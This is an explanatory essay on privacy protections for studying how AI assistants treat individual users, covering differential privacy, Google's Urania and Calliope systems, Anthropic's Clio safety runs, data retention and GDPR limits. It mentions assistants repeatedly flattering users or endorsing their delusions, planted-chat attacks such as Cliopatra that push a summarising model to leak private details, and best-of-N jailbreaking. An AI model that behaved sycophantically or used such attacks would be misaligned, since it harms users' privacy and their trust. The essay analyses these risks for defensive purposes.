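Repeated totals for a fixed group can also expose someone through subtraction. Suppose a company reports that an assistant repeatedly endorsed false beliefs for 1,000 people in a study. One person withdraws, and the company corrects the figure to 999. Anyone who knows who withdrew can now tell that the assistant repeatedly endorsed that person's false beliefs. If the company took a fresh sample each time, the figure would change for many reasons, and nobody could draw that conclusion.

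Following a fixed group of accounts would also weaken the defence against planted chats. An ordinary study draws a new random sample each time, so the attacker's chats have to be selected again. If a company follows the same accounts for a year, any fake accounts in the original sample stay in it, and the attacker can plant new chats through them after reading the first results. The target would still have to be in the group, but an attacker who found evidence of that in one release could expect the target to be in the next.

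A company could avoid some of these problems by choosing only accounts that existed before it planned the study, publishing once at the end, and rounding its figures so that one person's withdrawal would not show. It could also publish only a few totals for the whole group, such as how many users encountered a behaviour once, twice or never. Those totals would still show variation between users but give an attacker no description to manipulate. If the company also described the affected users, it would bring back the written descriptions that the Cliopatra attack exploits.

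## Differential privacy and the difference between protecting a conversation and protecting a person

Rounding a published count does not always hide one person's withdrawal. If a company rounds to the nearest hundred, a fall from 1,050 to 1,049 appears as a fall from 1,100 to 1,000. Differential privacy adds random noise to the figures instead.

### The definition

Call two datasets neighbours if one contains exactly one more record than the other. Let *M* be the procedure that turns a dataset into a release, including its random noise. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours *D* and *D*′ and every set *S* of possible releases,

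Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*] + δ

Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result. If δ is zero, including the record can multiply that probability by at most e^ε, so seeing the release can't change anyone's estimate of the odds that the record was included by more than that factor. Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 10% chance that a dataset includes a woman's conversation about her divorce. The release could raise that to at most 11% if ε is 0.1, 23% if ε is 1, and 94% if ε is 5.

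The other number, δ, allows a small chance that this limit fails. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) gives 0.1 as a typical ε and describes δ as a cap on the probability of a catastrophe, such as publishing the entire dataset, so δ has to be tiny. Unlike k-anonymity, the guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows, even if they wrote every other record.

The simplest way to protect a count is to add Laplace noise. The probability of noise near a value *z* is proportional to e^(−|*z*|/*b*), where

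*b* = the most that one record can change the count ÷ ε

The standard deviation of this noise is √2 × *b*. If one record changes the count by one and ε is 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4.

Engineers can combine such steps using two rules. Under the post-processing rule, anything engineers calculate from a private release without using the original data again is just as private. Under the composition rule, the ε values of separate releases from the same data add up, and so do the δ values.

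### How Urania works

Google researchers used these rules to build a private counterpart to Clio. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe a system with five steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation in up to 20 words, and software turns the summary into an embedding.
2. A private version of k-means chooses cluster centres, with enough noise that no single conversation has much effect on them. Software assigns each conversation to its nearest centre but never releases the assignments.
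3. Software adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Software counts the keywords and adds noise to the counts.
5. A model writes a name and a description for each cluster from its top keywords alone.

The total ε is the sum of the values for steps 2, 3 and 4. Having thousands of clusters doesn't increase it, because each conversation belongs to only one. The last step adds nothing to ε, by the post-processing rule. The noise can push an empty cluster past the size threshold. Urania gives such a cluster random keywords, so the model may describe a group that contains no conversations.

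The keyword list could itself leak private information, such as a surname. Liu and colleagues built one list from public WildChat conversations. They built others from the private conversations, keeping only keywords that enough conversations shared. If each conversation contributes up to five keywords, ε is 1 and δ is one in a million, their formula requires a noisy count above 66, and the noise can never exceed 66. A keyword from a single conversation is therefore kept only if its noise reaches the maximum. The chance of this happening to any of a conversation's five keywords is less than one in a million.

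### Why the model's behaviour doesn't matter

Clio's privacy depends partly on Claude following an instruction to omit personal information, whereas Urania's guarantee holds even if the model ignores every instruction. In step 4, the model might choose absurd keywords, or a user might plant text in a chat telling it which ones to choose. In either case, the software accepts at most five keywords from the list, so one conversation changes at most five counts by one each, and the noise is large enough for that worst case. The model also reads each conversation separately, so one user's text can't affect the keywords chosen for another user's conversation.

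In step 5 the model has no private text to repeat, so the attack in *CLIOPATRA* could not make it copy details from a genuine chat. An attacker could still fill a cluster with planted chats and look for the effect of the target's five keywords. Whether the noise would hide that effect depends on ε. If ε for the keyword counts is 5, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is only slightly more than the single vote it has to hide.

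Knop and Liu (2025) say in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that even if the keywords contain sensitive data, the summaries will not. That is fair for details found in only one conversation, but a phrase shared by thousands of conversations can pass every step. Noise would not have hidden the open-source project that Imperial College's auditors identified if its name had been on the keyword list.

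### What the noise costs

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with Simple-Clio, a simplified version of Clio that they wrote because Anthropic hasn't published Clio's code. They ran both on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The totals in the table include 1 each for the cluster sizes and the keyword list.

| ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Simple-Clio topics that Urania also found | Comparisons in which a model preferred Urania's summary |
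|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | No limit | 91% | Not given |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% | 64% |

Liu and colleagues label the last row "high privacy", but its total ε of 5 could still raise the colleague's suspicion from 10% to 94%. Even with this weak guarantee, Urania produced only about 300 topic clusters, down from about 3,700 in the second row, mainly because private k-means placed many centres where there were no conversations. The researchers could not tell which topics disappeared first. Small clusters seem the most likely to go, including any formed by conversations that show a rare fault in an assistant.

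The model judge's preference for Urania is weak evidence of quality. When a model scored each summary on its own from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4. In one conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. Simple-Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suggest that "Russian" may not have been on the keyword list, and that human judges might be more sensitive to such losses of detail than models are.

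Their privacy test is also inconclusive. They ran each system on about 100 invented conversations, with or without one sensitive health conversation, and tried to detect whether it was included by checking how closely any summary resembled it. They measured success as the probability that a run with the conversation would produce a closer match than a run without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The attack scored 0.58 against Simple-Clio and 0.53 against Urania with ε at 21. With 100 runs of each type, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so chance could explain the difference. Urania's privacy claim rests on the proof rather than on this test.

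In October 2026 a larger Google team published a successor, *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), that does not use private clustering. A model suggests keywords for each document, and *CALLIOPE* releases noisy counts of the common ones. A model then proposes topics from those counts and sorts the documents into them, and the process repeats within each topic. As the noise increases, fewer keywords survive and the topics become broader. If none survive, the model proposes topics from general knowledge, and only the noisy topic sizes contain any information about the data.

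The team tested Calliope on six collections, including bank customers' queries and film reviews, with ε as low as 0.1. A model judge matched documents to the right description more often with Calliope than with Urania, and Calliope also did better in side-by-side comparisons. On the largest collection, Calliope cost about $175 to run, compared with $40 for Urania. None of the six collections consisted of chatbot conversations, so it is unclear how much detail Calliope would keep on ordinary ChatGPT or Claude traffic.

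### Someone with 30 conversations

Both systems protect individual conversations rather than whole users, because their neighbouring datasets differ by one conversation. Knop and Liu describe ε as limiting the influence of "any single user's contributions", which is true of Urania only if each user has one conversation. Liu and colleagues state this limitation and leave user-level protection to future work.

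Vadhan gives a rule for how the guarantee weakens. If a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private for one record, then for *k* records together it is

(*k*ε, *k* × e^(*k*ε) × δ)-differentially private

The table applies this rule to one person's conversations, starting from a δ of one in a million. A δ of 1 or more guarantees nothing, because every probability is at most 1.

| Conversations from one person | Starting from ε = 0.1 | Starting from ε = 1 |
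|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε = 0.1, δ = 0.000001 | ε = 1, δ = 0.000001 |
| 5 | ε = 0.5, δ = 0.000008 | ε = 5, δ = 0.0007 |
| 10 | ε = 1, δ = 0.00003 | ε = 10, δ = 0.2 |
| 30 | ε = 3, δ = 0.0006 | No guarantee |
| 100 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

For someone with 30 conversations, a strict ε of 0.1 per conversation adds up to 3, which could raise an observer's suspicion about them from 10% to about 69%. An ε of 1 gives that person no guarantee, because the guarantee stops holding at the twelfth conversation. With Urania's strongest setting, an ε of 5, it would stop holding at the third if δ were one in a million.

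Without a guarantee, information could leak, though it won't necessarily. Suppose one person discusses a rare illness in 30 conversations, and Urania puts all 30 in one cluster and samples them all. The count for that illness rises by up to 30. With an ε of 1 for the keyword counts, the noise has a standard deviation of about 7, which would easily hide one conversation but do little to hide 30.

People with the most conversations therefore have the least protection, and their assistants have also had the most opportunity to diverge. Memory probably makes this worse. If an assistant brings up a user's illness in conversations about travel, cooking and work, the illness appears in many records, and removing any one of them makes little difference.

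A company could solve the problem by keeping one conversation per user, as Anthropic did in its study of personal guidance. Protecting a conversation would then be the same as protecting a person, but nobody could use the data to measure per-user divergence.

Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, keeps all of a person's records and limits their combined weight. Software scores each record against a list of concepts that is fixed in advance, adds up each user's scores, and shrinks the total if it exceeds a limit *B*:

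counted contribution = total × *B* ÷ (the larger of *B* and the size of the total)

If *B* is 1, a person's 30 conversations about one illness count no more than a single conversation. Laplace noise with *b* = *B*/ε then protects the whole person, however much they write. Razeghi tested this on Amazon and Yelp reviews with *B* set to 1. With Laplace noise, the ten concepts released had almost as much total weight as the true top ten at every ε tested. Restaurant and beauty-product reviews probably fit a fixed list more easily than private conversations do.

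Choosing the limit from the data can also leak information. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that limits how many groups one person can count towards and sets that limit at the 83rd percentile of users. An attacker could place Alice among 82 fake users who each belong to one group and 17 who each belong to two. Alice would then be at the 83rd percentile, so the limit would reveal whether she belongs to one group or two. The paper's remedy is to calculate the percentile with differential privacy as well.

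Limiting each person's weight in this way produces private totals, but to show per-user divergence the release has to count people.

### Publishing the spread

In a hypothetical example, a company scores 100,000 users by the share of their conversations in which the assistant was sycophantic. It sorts the users into ten bins by score (below 10%, 10% to 20%, and so on) and adds Laplace noise with ε = 1 to each bin's count.

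Adding or removing a user changes one bin by one, even if that user had 5,000 conversations. The noise therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.4. A bin of 50 users might appear as 49 or 52, and the error would be more than three about 5% of the time. The errors in all ten bins would be below 5.3 at least 95% of the time. A bin with one user would look much like an empty one.

This noise gives an ε of 1 for hiding whether someone is in the data. Hiding the score of a person known to be in the data is harder because moving them between bins changes two counts. For that purpose, the same noise gives an ε of 2, so a 10% suspicion that a person is in the top bin could rise to at most 45%. Doubling the noise would bring ε back to 1 and raise the standard deviation to 2.8, which is still small compared with 50.

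The company could also split each bin by whether the user had memory switched on. That would make 20 bins without weakening the privacy guarantee, since each user would still be in only one. Readers could then see whether high scores were more common among users with memory on, though not whether memory caused them.

Privacy noise would be the smallest source of error in such a study. Suppose each user has ten conversations, and the assistant has the same 9% chance of being sycophantic in each one, whoever the user is. By chance alone, about 22,500 of the 100,000 users would encounter sycophancy in at least 20% of their conversations. Analysts would have to compare the published bins with the spread expected from chance, or draw two conversations per user and publish how many users encountered the behaviour in both. An error of one or two users would hardly matter to the earlier hypothetical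 comparison between 20 such users and 1,000.

Publishing repeatedly either weakens the protection or requires more noise. Twelve monthly histograms of the same users, each with an ε of 1, have a combined ε of 12, which gives almost no protection. Keeping the yearly total at 1 would leave an ε of 1/12 for each month and raise the standard deviation of the noise to 17. With that much noise, the company could still track monthly changes in a bin of 5,000 users but not in a bin of 50.

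### Building the scores

The histogram protects users from people who see the published figures. But to produce it, the company first has to link each person's conversations, use a model to judge them, and calculate a score for every user.

Google has a system that does similar work without its staff seeing the data. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its use in Recorder, a transcription app for Pixel phones. If a user has turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting, the phone encrypts some transcripts and uploads them to a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a server designed so that even its operator can't see the data inside. There a small model, Gemma 3 4B, answers a set question about each transcript, such as what its topic is or whether the user is frustrated. Only a noisy histogram of the answers leaves the environment,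 even if an analyst writes a question to single out one person.

Before uploading anything, the phone checks that the software controlling the decryption keys matches a version in a public log. The keys work only for approved programs. According to Cheu and colleagues, the rules attached to each upload also fix ε and δ and limit how many times Google may use the data. Google therefore can't repeat the same analysis to average away the noise.

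The privacy guarantee here also depends on what counts as one record. Lagzdin and Ramage report a user-level ε of 1 for Recorder, but Cheu and colleagues say the system currently protects one upload. It protects a person for a week, for example, only if the phone sends that week's data as a single upload. The team plans to put a hidden identifier inside the encrypted data so software can regroup uploads by user. The same regrouping could let a company calculate sycophancy scores inside the protected hardware and release only the ten noisy counts.

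The hardware has weaknesses that may let an attacker infer something from the programs' timing or patterns of memory use. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) predicts that researchers will keep finding such flaws, and describes a further layer of cryptography in which the server adds up encrypted values and decrypts only the noisy total. Because the server cannot read an individual's data, a model would first have to evaluate the conversations on the user's own device.

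Scale is another constraint. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Google's system can process around 100,000 inputs per batch, using ordinary processors and the same small model. If each of the 100,000 users in the example had 20 conversations, the study would need about 20 batches. A model that small may also assess sycophancy poorly.

Recorder's transcripts start on people's phones, whereas companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already hold their users' conversations on their servers. Protected hardware would not hide those conversations from the company, but it could let the company avoid creating a new record of how the assistant treats each person. Without such hardware, the company would have to hold a list of 100,000 accounts with a score beside each one, and users would depend on its internal rules about who could open it.

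## Account-linked monitoring, human review and what users have agreed to

Anthropic already produces Clio results that staff can trace to individual accounts. It does this to catch people who misuse Claude, and the privacy rules for this work differ from those for its research.

### Clio without the threshold and the audit

Tamkin and colleagues describe running Clio for safety purposes without the aggregation threshold and the final audit of cluster descriptions, two of its four privacy layers. Only a small number of authorised Anthropic staff can see the results. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the company's Trust and Safety team can read flagged conversations in a secure environment.

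In one run, Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords, all on the same topic and spread across many accounts. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, and each looked like an ordinary marketing task on its own. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they belonged to an automated network using the free version of Claude to generate spam, and banned them. In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. In a third, several accounts were reselling access to Claude.

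The reselling case suggests why Anthropic removes the threshold. It involved several accounts, and a research run would probably discard a group that small. The spam cluster might have been large enough to meet the threshold, but a research run would have given analysts only a description of it and no way to find the accounts.

Safety runs also cover many people who have done nothing wrong. Before the 2024 US elections, Claude picked out conversations about American politics and voting, and staff reviewed the resulting clusters. Some clusters led to further runs, limited reading of conversations and the removal of accounts, mostly for producing campaign material. Other clusters were harmless, such as explanations of how the US political system works, but software had still sorted those users' political conversations without a minimum group size.

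Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts based on a cluster, because innocent users can end up in the same cluster as a spammer. Here, a human reader can protect those users by noticing that the software was wrong.

When employees use Clio for research, by contrast, they get no access to raw conversations, according to Anthropic.

### Thirty days of records

Software can find a pattern across conversations only if somebody keeps them. Many business customers had zero data retention, meaning the AI company didn't keep their prompts or the model's replies. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* withdrew that option for the company's most capable models from 9 June 2026, starting with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic now keeps business customers' prompts and replies with these models for 30 days. The change didn't affect consumer plans, because Anthropic already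 kept those conversations.

One reason Anthropic gives is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each variation had a 1% chance of working (an invented figure), an attacker who sent 300 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Software that checks each request and then discards it can't link the 300 variations. Anthropic also mentions espionage and extortion campaigns, which may be detectable only across many requests.

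By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can read them in controlled circumstances, such as when automated systems flag something, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

Anthropic expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. Customers did object, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists the objections the company heard while consulting more than 100 organisations. Customers would have had to update contracts and tell their own clients that another company now held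 their data. Some also work under strict rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

Anthropic's new system lets a business keep the records in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still searches a rolling window of traffic for misuse, but it sends any flags to the customer's staff, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the 30-day rule was still the default in November 2026, when it also applied to the new Fable 5.2. Eligible customers could have zero retention with the Fable models while the new system was being rolled out.

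### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previews a different approach, Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions. OpenAI's earlier checks for zero-retention customers assessed each interaction separately, so they could miss someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, an example Channel Insider quotes.

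The content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that OpenAI's staff don't have. If the software detects a possible risk, the customer gets a full alert, and OpenAI learns only the risk's category and severity. OpenAI's staff can't read the flagged content unless the customer shares it. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material.

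OpenAI describes this as preserving zero data retention. That is accurate in that OpenAI doesn't hold the records, but they still exist because the software needs them to compare conversations. In its developer documentation, OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular customers and models, with written notice. Under one alternative, "Private Retention", it keeps content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under another, "Safety Retention", which it uses only to investigate or prevent severe risks, staff may read content that its classifiers flag.

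A study of per-user divergence could borrow much of this design. Software could compare one person's conversations, check whether the assistant keeps endorsing the same false belief, and release only a category and a severity. A 30-day window might be too short, since some delusions build up over months. Judging whether a belief is false is also harder than spotting 300 versions of one request.

So far, both companies have built these protections for organisations. Someone who confides in ChatGPT about a divorce has less control over the record of that conversation than a bank has over its programmers' requests. A version for individuals would also need someone suitable to receive the alerts. A bank has a security team for this, but a person whose assistant has been confirming their delusion would receive the alert alone and might well ask the same assistant whether to believe it.

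### Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, though it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. A person who works with the conversations told Cox they didn't think users knew.

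According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), reviewers can also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review for users who have turned on the relevant setting, and that it removes account identifiers first.

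These reports are consistent with the claim that aggregate research needs no human reader, because that claim covers routine research runs and the contractors' work is to improve the model. Even for research, Anthropic's staff read 200 conversations to check Clio's summaries. A user who hears that Anthropic or OpenAI can study conversations without reading them may still reasonably conclude that nobody reads them. The table compares four uses of conversations.

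| Use | Whose conversations | Who may read them | Connection to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio research | Consumers | Nobody, in routine runs | Software counts separate accounts |
| Clio safety runs | Consumers and some business traffic | A few authorised staff, if flagged | Staff can trace results to accounts |
| Rating ChatGPT's replies | ChatGPT users | Hundreds of contractors | No username, but a summary of memories |
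| Private Safety Processing with zero retention | Eligible business customers | The customer | OpenAI learns the type and severity of a risk |

The reasons Tamkin and colleagues give for sparing users and reviewers from manual review apply equally to the contractors' work. Heavy users are also more likely to have a conversation read. If contractors read, hypothetically, one in every 10,000 conversations, someone with 1,000 conversations would have about a 10% chance of having at least one read.

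Including the memory summary makes human review more intrusive, but it also helps reviewers judge replies, because it may show reasons for an answer that a classifier with only the transcript would miss. But a contractor rating separate conversations from many people would be unlikely to notice that one person gets the same bad advice every week.

### Purposes users did not expect

One privacy objection is that people tell an assistant something to get help, and the company then uses it for another purpose. Like some other objections, it doesn't depend on anyone re-identifying a user from published results.

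The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with them. It treats scientific research and statistics as compatible if there are suitable safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. An explanatory passage adds that nobody should use statistical results, or the data behind them, to make decisions about a particular person. Clio's research runs fit that description, but its safety runs need a separate justification because their purpose is to decide whether to act against somebody's account. Preventing abuse of a service is a fairly strong justification for doing so.

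The legal test depends largely on the purposes the company specified, which may be far from what the user had in mind. In its European privacy policy, OpenAI lists improving its services and conducting research among its purposes. That wording is broad enough to cover a study of emotional reliance, but someone describing a panic attack to ChatGPT is unlikely to be thinking of such a study.

The same policy lists personalising advertisements for people on the Free and Go plans as one use of data. A label such as "seeks comfort from ChatGPT" could be useful to an advertiser even after OpenAI has deleted the conversation behind it, so limits on how data may be used need to cover labels as well as text. The policy isn't evidence that OpenAI has used research labels for advertising.

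Outsiders may also demand records that a company made for research. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) objects to the newspaper's demand for 20 million private ChatGPT conversations. A lawyer suing over harm from chatbots could be just as interested in a list of accounts where the assistant had endorsed a delusion, so the surest protection is not to keep such a list.

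### Weak consent and the cost of asking

Few users have actively agreed to aggregate research. Tamkin and colleagues point to Anthropic's privacy policy, which allows the company to analyse aggregated and anonymised interactions. They acknowledge that some users may find a system like Clio invasive regardless of its protections and may trust Anthropic less because of it.

Under the GDPR, consent has to be specific, informed and as easy to withdraw as to give. But a company can sometimes rely instead on a "legitimate interest", which it has to weigh against the interests of the people affected. Those people then have a right to object, which is a weaker form of control because only users who know about the research can use it.

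OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose whether their chats help improve its models, and gives them controls for memory. Temporary chats don't create memories, and OpenAI doesn't use them to improve its models while they remain temporary. These controls are useful, but making choices about training and memory is different from agreeing to have chats analyzed. Someone might be happy for ChatGPT to learn from their chats and still not want a classifier to score them for loneliness.

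Companies also have to tell people what happens to their data. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that this duty applies before a company passes data on, even if the recipient can't identify anyone. OpenAI therefore couldn't avoid the duty by arguing that contractors don't know who wrote a prompt. 404 Media, which published Cox's report, asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer, but it pointed to a help page after the report came out.

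Giving users more choice would make some research less accurate. Suppose an assistant repeatedly misleads 1% of its users, and those users care more about privacy than others do. If half of them opt out of research and 10% of everybody else does, the measured rate falls to 0.56%. If research is instead opt-in, and 5% of the affected users and 20% of the others agree, the measured rate is 0.25%. The study would then underestimate the rate by about three quarters, and nobody could detect the error from the results alone.

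An opt-out that users can easily find seems a reasonable compromise for research that releases only counts. Reading someone's conversations together with their memories is much more intrusive, so there is a strong case for asking permission first, even though fewer people would take part.

### Facts about groups

Aggregate results can harm people without identifying any of them. Tamkin and colleagues call this a risk to group privacy, because a result could reveal something sensitive about a community. Their safeguards include leaving location out of Clio's analyses. But they also used Clio to compare languages, and found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about care for the elderly.

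That finding is harmless. But if a study found that speakers of a minority language were unusually likely to ask how to leave their country, a hostile government could use the result against all speakers of that language, including people who had never used Claude. Anthropic's threat model excludes facts about very large groups, so this would probably not count as a harm under it.

European law doesn't help much here either, because the GDPR protects only identifiable people. It no longer covers a result that meets the European criteria for anonymisation, even if that result damages the reputation of a million people.

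The law is much stricter about the step before publication, when a model labels individual users' conversations. The GDPR generally forbids processing data that reveals someone's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation without explicit consent or another listed exception. The exception for research needs a basis in EU or national law. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the ban also covers data that reveals these facts indirectly, as a partner's name can reveal sexual orientation. The ban would very likely cover a classifier's label for possible psychosis.

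This makes some kinds of per-user divergence hard to study. Analysts can't find out whether an assistant gives religious users worse medical advice without knowing which users are religious. OpenAI avoided the problem in its study of names by supplying the names itself. That works for a cue researchers can insert into a request, but not for beliefs a user has revealed over a year of conversations.

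### The profile behind the count

User-level analysis also creates new information about each person. The company can learn things from the individual scores behind a noisy histogram that are not in any single conversation.

The GDPR defines "profiling" as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their health, interests or behaviour. OpenAI's labels for users' emotional cues appear to fit this definition. A score for how often ChatGPT flattered someone is a less clear case, because it evaluates ChatGPT. But evaluating ChatGPT is hard to separate from evaluating the user when its behaviour depends on them. For example, a high score for endorsing delusions implies that the user has delusions.

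People have a right to ask for a copy of the data a company processes about them. If the company keeps the scores in a form it can link to accounts, a user could in principle request their own and learn that their assistant agrees with them far more than with other people. Deleting the scores immediately after counting them, or calculating them inside protected hardware, would prevent misuse, but users could then no longer obtain their scores. That is probably acceptable for most people, since few would know to ask.

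### The case for looking

If companies never link a person's conversations, they may miss harm that falls repeatedly on a few users. Outside researchers don't have the records, and people who have been misled usually don't know it. Tests before release can't find this harm either, because they lack each user's history with the assistant.

Companies have also already accepted linking an account's conversations for other purposes. Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that some misuse is visible only across many interactions, and the same reasoning applies when the assistant is at fault. It would be odd to link conversations to check whether a user is a spammer, but call it too intrusive to check whether Claude has been misleading that user for months.

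A company can defend account-linked monitoring for cyberattacks by pointing to victims outside the conversation. That defense is weaker when an assistant misleads a user, because the person harmed is also the person whose privacy is at stake, and they might prefer not to be monitored. Justifying one use of data also does not automatically justify the next. If it did, a company could expand its analysis without limit through a series of small additions.

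These objections are weaker when a study needs only totals. A company could score a random sample of users who had been told about the research and had not opted out, publish how many encountered a behaviour repeatedly, and delete the scores. If the total were high, the company could change the model or its memory system for everyone without identifying the users affected.

But the company could not warn those people, because by then it would have deleted the scores. Even if it had kept them, using them to contact someone would be a decision about a particular person, which the GDPR's allowance for statistics does not cover. To reach a user whose assistant has spent a year agreeing that their family is spying on them, the company would need results linked to the account, as in Clio's safety runs, and probably a person to read the conversations before contacting the user.
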